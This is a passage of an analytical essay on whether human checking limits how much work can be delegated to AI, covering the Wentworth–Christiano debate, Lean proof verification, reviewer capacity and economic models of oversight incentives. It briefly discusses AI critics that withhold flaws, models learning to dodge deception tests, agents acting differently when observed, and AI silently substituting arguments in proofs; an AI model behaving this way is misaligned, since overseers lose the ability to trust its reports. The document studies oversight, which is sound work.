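Wentworth has argued for years with Paul Christiano, first author of the diamond-in-the-vault report, about how far the easy cases generalise. The answer matters a great deal because Christiano, as Wentworth understands him, expects people to make advanced AI safe mainly by delegating the research to AI.

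Christiano begins his case that checking work is easier than doing it with everyday examples. Reviewing a scientific paper is easier than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort it took to commit, and people can tell that software is useful without being able to write it. Wentworth replies that these examples are a biased sample, because people tend to outsource the jobs whose results they can judge.

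A checker who is free to reject unclear work doesn't have to settle hard cases like the program that may never stop. Christiano illustrates this with a pile of sand. If you ask for a pile more than six inches tall and get one of 6.0000001 inches, you would need very precise instruments to check it, but you can just ask for a taller pile. Likewise, someone who receives a program that might or might not stop can ask for one that obviously does.

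Wentworth worries that work can look clear when it isn't. An adversary may search for a program or plan that will fool the checker, so the check has to hold up against every possible input. Wentworth also argues that reviewing papers seems easy only because reviewers are allowed to miss errors. If a missed error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Christiano replies that nobody would then feel competent to write papers either. Christiano agrees that investigators won't catch all fraud, but thinks delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching it.

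In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (June 2024), Wentworth makes a different argument, that people without expertise can miss problems even when no one is trying to deceive them. Wentworth looks around the house at objects such as a keyboard, a chair and a refrigerator, and expects that research into almost any of them would reveal a fault worth paying to avoid. For instance, a badly placed screen makes your neck sore, but you may not connect the two for years. Since buyers don't know what to look for, manufacturers have little reason to fix such faults. Wentworth expects people who delegate to AI to be in the same position as these buyers, and calls their incompetence a major bottleneck.

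More evidence from the worker doesn't always help such a buyer. Suppose an AI gives Wentworth a mathematical proof that one refrigerator is best by his own long-term values. The proof has to start from assumptions about those values, and Wentworth says he doesn't understand his values well enough to tell whether the assumptions are right. Choosing the refrigerator isn't a problem in NP, and more computing power wouldn't make it one, because nobody has specified the conditions a right answer must satisfy.

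Rohin Shah and Mark Xu, two researchers who know Christiano's views, replied that Wentworth had misstated them. Christiano claims that checking is easier than doing, which can be true even when checking is hard. Xu notes, for example, that Christiano thinks it is difficult to tell whether somebody is good at their job. For Shah, hidden faults in a refrigerator are a problem for the claim only if it would be easier to build a better refrigerator from scratch than to notice the faults.

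Wentworth argues that a single hard-to-check property can block delegation if people's survival depends on it. Possible examples include whether a system is strategically deceptive and whether it is secretly building another AI. Xu doubts that checking is all or nothing, because people can detect some kinds of deception, and what they learn from the simple kinds may help them detect subtler ones.

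The two sides are partly answering different questions. In the payment example, checking took two hours and everything else took eight, so checking was easier than doing, as Christiano says, but it still limited the whole job to a fivefold speedup. Even if Christiano's claim held for every task in the economy, human checking would remain a bottleneck, because once AI does the work almost instantly, the job takes about as long as the check.

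Wentworth seems right about expertise for some tasks and wrong for others. In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on teaching university mathematics, Osano (2026) observes that some checks take little effort and are limited in scope, while others take nearly as much skill as doing the work. A student can check the solution of an equation by substituting it back in, but may need to know almost enough to write a long proof before they can find the gap in it.

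### One hidden security hole

Wentworth and Christiano come closest to a testable disagreement over security. Both accept that it is harder to verify that arbitrary software is secure than to write secure software, but they disagree about how much that matters.

Suppose the online shop buys a refund program of 10,000 lines. It asks staff for a password, but anyone who enters one particular 20-digit order number gets in without one. The shop's engineer could test order numbers, but there are 10²⁰ of them, so trying them all at a million a second would take about three million years. Reading the code at 200 lines an hour would take 50 hours. But the engineer would have to understand all 10,000 lines to catch a dishonest programmer who needs to disguise only one or two.

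Now suppose someone tells the engineer which number to enter. The engineer can confirm the hole in a few seconds by entering it once, without trusting the informant or following the informant's reasoning. This is Christiano's central reply. The order number is a witness, as 83 was, and the search for it can be delegated. Proposals for AI critics that point out flaws, and for debates between AI systems, build on the same idea.

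Christiano looked for flaws that would break the argument by staying hard to recognise even after someone had pointed them out. He read entries from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and found them fairly easy for laypeople to recognise once somebody had explained the trick. Wentworth was not persuaded. He considered not having seen such flaws weak evidence, because people wouldn't notice the ones that are too hard to recognise. As indirect evidence, he cited juries, which reach unreliable verdicts even after hearing one lawyer expose the faults in another's case. Another commenter pointed out that jurors may misunderstand or ignore the legal criteria, in which case their verdicts would be little evidence of how well they can follow an argument. In software, at least, someone who claims there is a security hole can prove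 it by exploiting it.

A commenter raised what looks like a more serious problem. People can fix each flaw that an AI points out, but they want work with no flaws left, and confirming any number of flaws doesn't show that none remain. It is therefore unclear what the shop should conclude when the critic reports no flaws.

That depends on how good the critic is. Suppose one in five programs of this kind has a hole, and the critic finds 90% of the holes that exist. If it reports nothing, the chance that the refund program has a hole falls from 20% to

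(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8) ≈ 2.4%.

For many purposes that is good enough. But if the critic can't see this type of hole, or has a reason not to report it, then when it reports nothing the chance of a hole is still 20%, while the shop believes it is 2.4%. The shop can test the critic by planting holes, but only of types that its own engineers can think of. So Christiano is right that confirming a flaw takes little work, but confidence that no flaw remains depends on knowing how often the critic misses one.

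Engineers often avoid the problem by restricting the work to forms that are easy to check. One commenter gives the example of websites that let the public write posts. It is hard to verify that raw HTML, the code that web pages are made of, is harmless, so many sites accept only a much simpler formatting language in which users can do little damage. Users lose some freedom, but nobody has to inspect their code.

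### Human judgement and the outside world

Some work can't be verified by inspection alone, however careful. *LLM verification* (Cunningham, 2025) distinguishes internal properties, which human judgement settles, from external ones, which depend on facts about the outside world. Whether a joke is funny is internal, because if people laugh, it is funny. Whether a medical treatment works is external, because a panel of doctors could all find it convincing and still be wrong.

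Cunningham expects internal properties to be easy to check and external ones to be hard. This is often true, but not always. A shop can check in a second whether its server is running, which is an external property. People may need months to decide what they think of a new city plan, since they may not know what they want until they have lived with part of it.

The distinction is more useful for working out what a better checker could do. In the payment example, the manager can judge within a minute whether the message to customers is polite, and an AI that has seen enough of the manager's decisions could predict that judgment. Whether three retries recover more sales than two depends on what customers and banks do. A clever AI might forecast this well, but the shop would have to run the system for a few weeks to know. Wei's bison diet is an extreme case, because even a very intelligent checker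 would have to wait for the diet to affect people's health.

Cunningham also predicts that documents will increasingly come with a checklist of properties that AI has verified, such as accurate citations or consistency with the tax rules. For users, the corresponding advice is to ask an AI for both an answer and a way to verify it. Mathematicians can already ask for the most demanding kind of verification.

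### How a machine checks a proof

A mathematical proof can look convincing and be wrong. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that any map can be coloured with four colours so that neighbouring countries differ. Mathematicians accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood produced a map on which Kempe's method failed. The flaw was easy to confirm once Heawood had shown it, as Christiano would predict, but mathematicians had missed it for eleven years.

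The four-colour theorem now has a formal proof, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as one checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People almost always use a computer for this because there are so many steps. With Lean, a widely used programming language and proof checker, it works as follows:

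1. Someone writes the statement of the theorem in Lean's language, with definitions of all its terms.
2. A person or an AI writes a proof. It doesn't matter how they found it or how many attempts failed.
3. Lean expands the proof into elementary logical steps.
4. A small program called the kernel checks every step and rejects the proof if any of them breaks the rules.
5. Someone confirms that the kernel really did check the main theorem, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms, the assumptions it accepts without proof. The Lean community's *Did you prove it?* lists these checks because an author could otherwise add the desired conclusion as an extra axiom.
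6. People read the statement and decide whether it says what they meant.

Wentworth is right that nobody can test a program on every input, but a proof can cover all of them, and the kernel can check the proof without understanding what the program is for. *Lean* (de Moura, 2026), a talk by Lean's creator, describes a general-purpose AI that translated the compression library zlib into Lean and then proved the code correct for every input. Such proofs used to be so laborious to write that few people asked for them, but when AI writes them, customers can refuse software that comes without one.

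The kernel is also a program and can have bugs. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid AI-assisted disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known claim about sequences of whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. de Moura (2026) explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a missing check in the kernel. A slightly outdated version of an independent checker also accepted it, because of an unrelated bug. Kiran Gopinathan reduced the problem to a short example and reported it, and Lean's developers had a fix ready within an hour.

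Lean has since added four more kernels, so that people can check the same proof with several programs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes how Claude, under heavy human supervision, wrote one of them and proved that its rules never lead to a contradiction. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, which assumes that set theory is consistent. Bugs could also remain in the software that turns the new kernel into a running program. People still have to trust a few small programs, but experts can study them for years, and the same programs check every proof.

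### Whether the statement says what people meant

No kernel can check whether a formal statement matches the claim people meant to prove. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call the danger of a mismatch "specification risk" and leave it to people to manage. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who has spent years promoting Lean, gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem states that, for positive whole numbers, *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* when *n* is 3 or more. A natural way to write this in Lean is false, because Lean's natural numbers include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

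That mistake is harmless in one respect, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would meet the condition, so the theorem would make no claim about any number and the kernel would accept a one-line proof.

An expert would spot either mistake at once, but some statements are much longer. The company Axiom has formally proved the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists all the basic building blocks of one type of algebraic structure. According to the Xena post, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem's statement means, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions of the most unusual groups. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof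 succeeded, because a theorem that says a list is complete would probably be false, and so impossible to prove, if an entry on the list were wrong. This reasoning doesn't apply to theorems that a wrong definition would make easier to prove.

OpenAI's October release shows that a machine can finish its part of the checking before people finish theirs. Leech and colleagues report that 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but that four days later nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. In November, the Xena post counted about 38 papers, out of 290 with Lean code, whose code did not state the main theorem, though OpenAI had never said that it did. For example, one paper proves a 1960 conjecture in algebra, but its Lean code proves only a corollary. The machine check was still worth having, because the three papers that OpenAI had to retract,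 over a sign error, all lacked Lean code.

Even when a theorem is stated correctly in Lean and its Lean proof is valid, the written proof that comes with it may be wrong. An AI translating a written proof into Lean may replace a faulty argument with one that works, without flagging the change. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, show that the Lean proof in OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, does not correspond to the written one. The Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but readers can't treat it as a check of the written argument.

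Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than determining whether programs stop, so no method can do it for every text. As with Wentworth's example, a mathematician can still send back an ambiguous sentence and ask for a clearer one.

### What two machine-checked results leave out

In December 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The four-dimensional sphere is the counterpart, in five-dimensional space, of the surface of a ball. The conjecture said that any smooth space with the same overall shape as this sphere can be matched to it smoothly, without creases or sharp corners in either direction. The model disproved it by constructing a single exception.

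People can tell what Lean proved without reading the proof. *GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) counted 327,902 lines of Lean code in the release, but the formal statement is short. It denies a version of the conjecture adapted from Mathlib, a library of definitions that human experts have checked, and the release permits only three standard axioms. A topologist can therefore judge the statement in an afternoon and leave checking the proof to Lean's kernel.

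The guarantee covers only the existence of one exotic sphere. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the six papers in the release also argue that there are infinitely many, and calculate the exact value of a geometric quantity for one of them. The Lean proof covers neither result. It also uses a different argument from the lead paper's, which relies on a mathematical tool that Kim Morrison helped to invent. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) regrets that the lead paper's argument has no Lean proof yet, and invites readers to have their own AIs work on one.

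Software has the same kind of limit. The zlib proof that de Moura describes covers every possible input, but it shows only that the program meets the proof's formal statement of correctness. For example, if that statement is that unpacking a compressed file always restores the original, the proof doesn't establish how long unpacking takes.

Suppose the online shop had a proof that its payment code cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Within those limits, the proof would be better than any amount of testing. But it would not cover larger inputs, and code that never has a memory error can still do the wrong thing, such as charge customers twice.

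### Work that has a score but no proof

Most work has no formal statement to prove, but some of it can be scored. Wei's main example in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* is AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has produced several new results in mathematics and in practical operations by guessing and checking. It tackles problems such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a fixed size. The outer hexagon can be measured for every arrangement that fits, so the system can check at once whether a new guess is better than the old ones.

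People could delegate some alignment research in the same way, if they could measure the failure they wanted to reduce. Suppose an AI agent is trying to make a model less deceptive, and a test scores each version of the model. The agent can try a method, look at the score and try again. By Wei's law, AI should learn to do this work well.

However, a score is a much weaker guarantee than a proof, which covers every case within its statement. A score covers only the cases that researchers tested, and it relies on the test measuring the right thing. Deception is also on Wentworth's list of properties that are hard to check. A method that lowers a model's deception score may have made the model more honest or just taught it to avoid the kinds of deception the test detects.

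## How does the capacity to check limit what can be delegated?

When work has neither a proof nor a trustworthy score, people have to inspect it, and they can inspect only so much in a day. Amdahl's law shows how far a slow check limits the speedup of a single task. The number of tasks people can safely delegate depends on how much they can inspect, how often the AI is wrong, and how many errors they can tolerate.

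### Ten reviewers and a thousand items

Suppose the AI agents at a company produce 1,000 items of work a day, such as pull requests or replies to complaints. The company has ten reviewers, and each checks 12 items a day, spending 40 minutes on each. Together they check 120 items and leave 880 unchecked. If 5% of the items contain an error, and the reviewers choose items at random and catch every error in the items they check, they find 6 errors a day on average and miss 44.

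| Items a day | Error rate | Errors found | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 6 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1.2 | 8.8 |
| 3,000 | 5% | 6 | 144 |
| 3,000 | 1% | 1.2 | 28.8 |

When the volume triples, the reviewers still find only 6 errors but miss 144 instead of 44, so a manager who tracks the number of errors found will see no change. A better AI can make up for the extra volume, but at 3,000 items a day its error rate would have to fall from 5% to about 1.5% to keep the number of missed errors at 44.

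*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026), a paper on institutions such as patent offices and courts, gives *V* × *L* ≤ *C* as the condition for checking everything properly. *V* is the number of items, *L* is the reviewer time each needs, and *C* is the reviewer time available. In the example, *V* × *L* is 667 hours a day and *C* is 80. The reviewers could look at all 1,000 items if they spent less than five minutes on each, but they would catch less. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less often valid.

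A company doesn't have to check everything, though, if it can tolerate some errors. Suppose it can live with ten missed errors a day. The most it can delegate is then

items checked + (tolerated errors / error rate).

| Error rate | Limit with 10 reviewers | Limit with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 320 items a day | 440 |
| 1% | 1,120 | 1,240 |
| 0.1% | 10,120 | 10,240 |

Ten more reviewers add 120 items whatever the AI's error rate. That is a large gain when the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and almost nothing when it is wrong 0.1% of the time. So for ordinary errors, a more accurate AI raises the amount that people can safely delegate, even if nobody reads faster. But the company has to know the error rate and be able to tolerate that kind of error. If even one missed error is too many, the company can delegate only the 120 items that people check, however good the AI is.

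Naito is more pessimistic because the number of items to review may keep growing. In December 2025, the Japan Patent Office received 82,188 applications, about 2.7 times as many as the month before, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting. If the review workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers gives them only 2.6 more years before they fall behind. Halving the growth rate nearly doubles the time left. Naito therefore wants institutions to limit how much they accept for review.

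This argument applies to institutions that anyone can send work to. A company that falls behind can run fewer agents, although it then loses some of their output. Naito also assumes that review capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, as it might if an office hired the same number of people annually. If capacity instead grew by a percentage that kept up with the growth in work, the reviewers would never fall behind. The number of human staff can't grow like that for long, but the number of AI checkers might.

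### What spot checks can't rule out

Companies usually estimate an error rate by checking a sample. If the true error rate is 1 in 1,000, the chance that reviewers find no errors in *n* randomly chosen items is 0.999ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is lower than that, the company needs this chance to be at most 5%, which takes 2,995 checks with no errors found. At this confidence level, the number of checks needed is roughly three divided by the error rate the company wants to rule out.

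The ten reviewers could do this in 25 working days if they found no errors. If they found one, they would need about 4,700 checks in total. Showing that the error rate is below one in a million would take them a century, because they would need to complete three million checks without finding an error. At 1,000 items a day, an error that rare would still happen about once every four years.

So spot checks can show that an AI's ordinary work is good enough, but not that it won't cause a rare disaster. They are also slow to catch rare errors. Suppose an agent exposes a customer's card details once in every 10,000 items, or about once every ten days. The reviewers see 12% of the items, so on average they miss about seven leaks before they catch one.

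The calculation also assumes that the agent works the same way whether or not anyone is checking, which the experiment with o3 gives some reason to doubt. And the company has to start counting again when it installs a new model. For rare disasters, it is usually better to restrict what the agent can do. If the agent has no permission to delete customer records, the company doesn't need three million checks to establish that it won't delete them.

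### Checking only when somebody has a reason to lie

Economists studied costly checks long before AI agents existed. The standard starting point is Robert Townsend's 1979 paper *Optimal contracts and competitive markets with costly state verification*. In this kind of model, one party knows how a venture turned out, and the other can find out only by paying for an audit.

Suppose a trader borrows money for a business that will earn either $200 or $60, and only the trader sees which. An audit costs the lender $10. Without audits, the trader would always claim to have earned $60. They can instead agree on a fixed repayment of, say, $120. If the trader pays it, the lender doesn't need to know what the business earned. If the trader claims they can't pay, the lender audits the books and takes whatever the business earned, so the trader gains nothing by lying. If one year in ten is bad, audits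 cost an average of $1 a year, compared with $10 for auditing every year. This contract is an ordinary loan, and the audit resembles bankruptcy.

This trick works less well for work delegated to an AI agent. The lender saves money because borrowers rarely say "I can't pay", which is the report that might be a lie. For an AI agent, the report that might be false is "the task is done", which is what agents usually report. Checking whenever the agent could gain from a false report would mean checking nearly everything. Townsend's trader also stays honest for fear of losing money, and it isn't clear what an AI agent has to lose.

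### A worker who decides whether to check

In Townsend's model, the party who might be cheated decides when to check. In an office, a worker who uses AI often makes that decision and does the checking, while the employer bears most of the harm from a mistake. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model that worker's choice in *Delegation and Verification under AI*. The table gives the symbols, with some letters simplified, and their default values.

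| Symbol | Meaning | Default value |
|---|---|---|
| *d* | Probability that the worker gives the task to AI | Worker chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| *s* | Effort the worker puts into checking, which is also its cost | Worker chooses, from 0 to 1 |
| *α* | The worker's skill at checking | Varies between workers |
| *β* | The worker's efficiency at doing the task by hand | Varies between workers |
| *h* | Chance of success by hand | 0.75 |
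| *a* | Chance that the AI succeeds | 0.65 |
| *φ* | Chance that the worker notices an AI error | 1 − 1/(1 + 2*αs*) |
| *C* | Cost to the worker of doing the task by hand | 5(1 − *β*) |
| *b* | What the worker gains from success | 8 |
| *ℓ* | What the worker loses from failure | 6 |

Using the AI costs nothing. A worker who notices an error does the task again by hand. The chance that the task succeeds is therefore

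(1 − *d*)*h* + *da* + *d*(1 − *a*)*φh*.

The three terms are success by hand, success by the AI, and success after the worker has caught the AI's error. The worker's cost is

(1 − *d*)*C* + *d*[*s* + (1 − *a*)*φC*],

and the worker chooses *d* and *s* to maximise *b* times the chance of success, minus *ℓ* times the chance of failure, minus this cost.

For a worker with efficiency 0.5, doing a task by hand costs 2.5 and yields a net payoff of 8 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 − 2.5 = 2. Delegating it without checking yields 8 × 0.65 − 6 × 0.35 = 3.1, so the worker delegates even though the AI fails more often.

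Checking the AI's work as well as delegating to it is worthwhile only if *α* is more than about 0.18. Turning a failure into a success is worth 14 to the worker, who gains 8 instead of losing 6. Redoing the task succeeds 75% of the time and reduces the payoff by 2.5, so catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8. The AI makes an error in 35% of tasks, so catching every error would be worth 0.35 × 8 = 2.8 per task. The first bit of effort raises the chance of noticing an error by 2*α* per unit, and each unit reduces the payoff by 1. The worker therefore gains from checking only if 2.8 × 2*α* is more than 1, which gives the threshold of about 0.18.

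A worker with a checking skill of 0.1 doesn't check, and succeeds 65% of the time. A worker with a skill of 1 does best with an effort level of 0.68, and notices 58% of the AI's errors at that level. This raises the success rate by 0.35 × 0.58 × 0.75, or 15 percentage points, to 80%.

The employer has more at stake. In the default case, it gains 14 from success and loses 12 from failure, but it counts only 30% of the worker's effort as a loss.

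| Worker with efficiency 0.5 | Chance of success | Payoff to worker | Payoff to employer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works by hand | 75% | 2.0 | 6.8 |
| Skill 0.1, delegates without checking | 65% | 3.1 | 4.9 |
| Skill 1, delegates and checks | 80% | 4.0 | 8.5 |
| Skill 1, AI succeeds 95% of the time, doesn't check | 95% | 7.3 | 12.7 |

AI makes both workers better off, but the employer loses when the less skilled worker uses it. This happens even though nobody in the model is lazy or mistaken about the AI, because the less skilled worker gains more from the saved effort than they personally lose from the extra failures.

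In the last row, the AI's own success rate has risen to 95%. Catching every error is now worth only 0.05 × 8 = 0.4 per task to the worker. The first unit of effort brings in at most 0.8 and costs 1, so even the most skilled worker stops checking. Success is still much higher than before, at 95% instead of 80%. But the same calculation with the employer's stakes gives a preferred effort of 0.75, which would raise success to about 97% and nearly halve the failures.

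That last figure favours checking because the model assumes that people never reject correct work. If the worker also wrongly rejected 10% of the AI's correct results and redid them by hand, a quarter of those would fail, and success would drop by about 2.4 points, erasing the whole gain from checking. As in the off-switch game, a fallible check can do harm once the machine is good enough.

Huang and colleagues chose the default values to make the model's behaviour visible, so 0.18 is not a finding about real workers. They also illustrate the model with one clinician who read 38 chest X-rays. The clinician matched the experts on all 14 conditions in 44.7% of cases alone and 39.5% with AI help, while the AI alone did so in 36.8%. In the model, this clinician's checking skill is 0.108, and the model implies that the clinician should work alone. But the researchers used these same results to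 set the model's parameters, so the fit can't confirm the model. They also left out cases in which the clinician overruled a correct AI, which the model can't represent.

### Why a slightly better AI can make results worse

In this model, the skilled worker gradually checks less as the AI's success rate rises, but the decision to delegate can change suddenly. The worker's checking effort falls from 0.68 at a 65% success rate to 0.39 at 80% and 0.13 at 90%, and it reaches zero at about 94%.

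A worker who is faster by hand, with an efficiency of 0.8, might have a checking skill of only 0.1. Doing a task by hand gives them a payoff of 3.5, after subtracting 1 for effort. Delegating it to an AI that succeeds 65% of the time gives them 3.1, so they do everything themselves and succeed 75% of the time. If the employer then installs an AI that succeeds 70% of the time, delegating without checking gives the worker 3.8, so they hand over everything. Their success rate falls from 75% to 70%, and the employer's payoff falls from 7.2 to 6.2, even though the AI is better.

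The worker delegates either every task or none because, for a given level of checking, each delegated task changes their payoff by the same amount. If delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating the rest. The switch happens here at an AI success rate of about 68%, so a tiny improvement from just below that rate to just above it moves the worker from never delegating to always delegating.

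Real workers probably adjust how much they delegate more gradually. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises faster and faster as the worker delegates more, some workers delegate only part of their work. Mixing easy and hard tasks also smooths the change. The employer still loses from some workers' decisions in both versions, so the conflict of interest matters more than the sudden jump.

Other changes make the loss more common. If the AI succeeds 65% of the time but our fast worker believes it succeeds 70% of the time, they delegate everything and their success rate falls by ten points. *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also studies how such misjudgements affect people's effort as AI improves. When Huang and colleagues limit the worker's time, some people who would have done the task by hand no longer have enough time, so they delegate it without checking. In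 this way, a shortage of time like that of the ten reviewers leads to unchecked work even when nobody decides to lower the standard.

### Why vigilance costs more as AI improves

An employer that wants more checking could pay for it, which is fairly simple if it can see how much effort people put into checks. In the model, a reward of 0.2 per unit of effort lowers the skill at which checking becomes worthwhile from 0.18 to 0.14. But a manager can rarely tell whether someone read a document carefully or just scrolled through it, so employers often pay for correct results instead.

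Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, of the Wharton School, found that paying people to check an AI's work becomes very expensive as the AI gets better. When the AI is rarely wrong, reviewers must spend effort on work that is almost always fine, so they need more and more pay to keep looking. Bastani and Cachon call this the human-AI contracting paradox, and Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* summarises their argument.

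Suppose a careful check catches any error but takes effort that a reviewer values at $2, and the employer pays a bonus for every item that turns out to be correct. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, checking raises the reviewer's chance of a bonus by 20 percentage points, so a $10 bonus is enough to make checking worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, the bonus has to be $200. At 0.1% it has to be $2,000, and the employer has to pay it on nearly every item, because nearly all of them are correct.

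If one item in 1,000 contains an error, a $2 check is worth having whenever an error would cost more than $2,000. A $2,000 check is worth having only when an error would cost more than $2 million. A great deal of work falls between those two thresholds, and the employer would like people to check it but won't pay $2,000 per item for them to do so.

Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. With a simple bonus of this kind, the expected payment must grow at least in proportion to 1/*p*, where *p* is the AI's error rate. More elaborate rules may slow the growth, but if a rule depends only on whether results are correct, the payment still rises without limit as *p* approaches zero.

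The proof assumes that the employer can't fine anyone. A fine of $2,000 for each missed error would also make a $2 check worthwhile at an error rate of 0.1% and would cost the employer nothing. But few people would accept a job on those terms, and those who did would want to be paid for the risk.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors instead. If the employer plants a mistake in 5% of the items and pays $40 for each one the reviewer corrects, the reviewer earns an average of $2 per item checked, however good the AI is. The reviewer can't tell in advance which items contain planted errors, so they must check them all. This seems a good way to motivate reviewers, and it also lets the employer measure how much they catch. It works only if the planted errors look like real ones and cover the right kinds of mistakes.

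According to Wharton, an employer may also respond by delaying better AI, accepting occasional failures, or even choosing a less reliable AI that keeps people engaged. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) had already described a similar trade-off between an AI's better choices and the need to keep a person motivated to learn.

Reviewers catch more errors when the AI fails in predictable places. Suppose half of the 50 daily errors in the first example occur in 100 items that reviewers can recognise as risky. If they check those and 20 others, they will find about 25 errors instead of 6. One in four of the risky items will contain an error, which also makes it much easier to stay alert. An employer may therefore do better with an AI that has known weaknesses than with one that makes fewer errors but makes them at random.

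### A model of the whole economy

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, apply the same concern to an entire economy. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) They compare two costs for every task. The cost to automate is

*H* / (*K* × *A*),

where *H* measures how complex the task is, *K* is computing power, and *A* is the knowledge available to the AI, both public and private. If computing power doubles, the cost of automating every task halves. The cost to verify is

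*w* × *t* / *S*,

where *w* is an expert's wage, *t* is the time until the true result becomes known, and *S* is the expert's experience. A programmer learns within milliseconds that a program won't compile, but an investor may wait years to learn whether a start-up was a good bet.

Suppose an engineer who earns $100 an hour needs two hours to check a piece of work, so the check costs $200. An engineer with twice the experience could do it in one hour, which would cost $100 at the same wage but $300 at three times the wage. Catalini and colleagues think pay often rises faster than experience at the highest levels of skill, which would make the best checkers the most expensive per check as well as per hour.

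The cost to verify doesn't depend on computing power, and most of the paper's conclusions follow from this. A firm automates a task if the AI costs less than a person's wage, and it can afford to check the result if the cost to verify is below a budget, *B*. These two conditions divide work into four zones. The examples are from the online shop.

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Can the firm afford to check? | Example |
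|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Correcting a price on the website |
| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Replacing the fraud detector with a method nobody there understands |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Repairing a broken packing machine |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Deciding what sort of business to be in ten years |

The verifiable share is the proportion of all tasks in the safe industrial zone, where AI can do the task cheaply and people can afford to check it. For example, in an economy with 100 equally important kinds of task, AI might do 40 cheaply and people might be able to afford to check 50, with 30 on both lists. The verifiable share is then 30%, and the other ten kinds that AI can do cheaply are in the runaway risk zone, where nobody can afford to check the work. If AI improves until it can do 90 kinds cheaply, while people can still check only 50, at least 40 kinds are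 in the runaway risk zone. However capable AI becomes, the verifiable share can't exceed 50% unless people can afford to check more kinds of task.

Catalini and colleagues also expect people to get worse at checking. In their model, people gain experience by doing the work or practising it, and lose it if they do neither. If AI does half of the practical work and nothing replaces the lost practice, experience eventually falls by half, and each check costs twice as much at a given wage. They call this the missing junior loop, because junior staff learn to judge work by doing it. As evidence, they cite a 16% relative decline in employment among people aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. This is consistent with their account, but it measures employment, not the ability to check. The model also assumes that people learn nothing from checking itself, which seems too pessimistic, since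 junior engineers surely learn something about code by reviewing it.

### Why firms don't wait

A cautious firm could leave the tasks in the runaway risk zone to people until someone found a cheaper way to check them. Catalini and colleagues expect many firms to delegate these tasks to AI without checks, because the firms get the savings and other people bear much of the harm.

Suppose a firm can have an AI do a task for $200 less than a person, and a proper check of the AI's work would cost $300. One time in a hundred, the AI makes a mistake that does $50,000 of damage, so the expected damage is $500 per task. If the firm uses the AI and pays for the check, it ends up $100 worse off than if a person had done the task. If it skips the check and pays only a tenth of the damage, it comes out $150 ahead, while society loses $300. The firm would stop using the AI without a check only if it had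 to bear more than 40% of the damage.

Timing and competition make it more tempting to skip checks. A firm that skips them saves money at once, while the damage may take years to appear. Checking raises a firm's costs, and the firm may be unable to charge more because customers often can't tell checked work from unchecked work. When one firm develops a better way to check, others benefit from its tools and experience without paying for them.

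If this is right, a shortage of checking limits how much people can delegate safely, but not necessarily how much they do delegate, and firms may well delegate more than is safe. Catalini and colleagues want the law to make firms pay for the damage their AI does. In the example, a firm that had to pay for all of the damage would leave the task to a person. Stricter liability would also make firms willing to spend more on checks, which would make some additional tasks safe to delegate. Insurers could have a similar effect by charging more to cover unchecked work.

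### What the model assumes

The conclusion that AI can't outgrow the need for human checkers depends on a formula in which checking uses only human time and experience. Catalini and colleagues also consider letting AI do the checking, in which case the cost of checking falls towards zero as computing power grows. They reject this option because the AI doing the checking may make the same mistakes as the AI being checked. They represent this risk with a large penalty, whose size they assume.

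Part of the answer also follows from how they define checking. Once a check becomes measurable, such as whether a program passes a set of tests, they count it as ordinary work that AI can do rather than as human verification. Human verification therefore includes, by definition, only the checks that still need people. This is a reasonable way to organise a model, but we can't use the model to show that the remaining part is large. Lean's kernel already does checks that once needed mathematicians, and the same might happen in other fields.

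Catalini and colleagues' treatment of waiting is also questionable. Their formula charges a year of an expert's wages, adjusted for experience, for a result that takes a year to appear. But the shop's engineer doesn't watch the payment system for a year. They reply that the expert is responsible for the outcome all that time, and that this responsibility has a price. It surely does, but the price should depend on how likely a failure is and how much damage it would do, and the formula includes neither.

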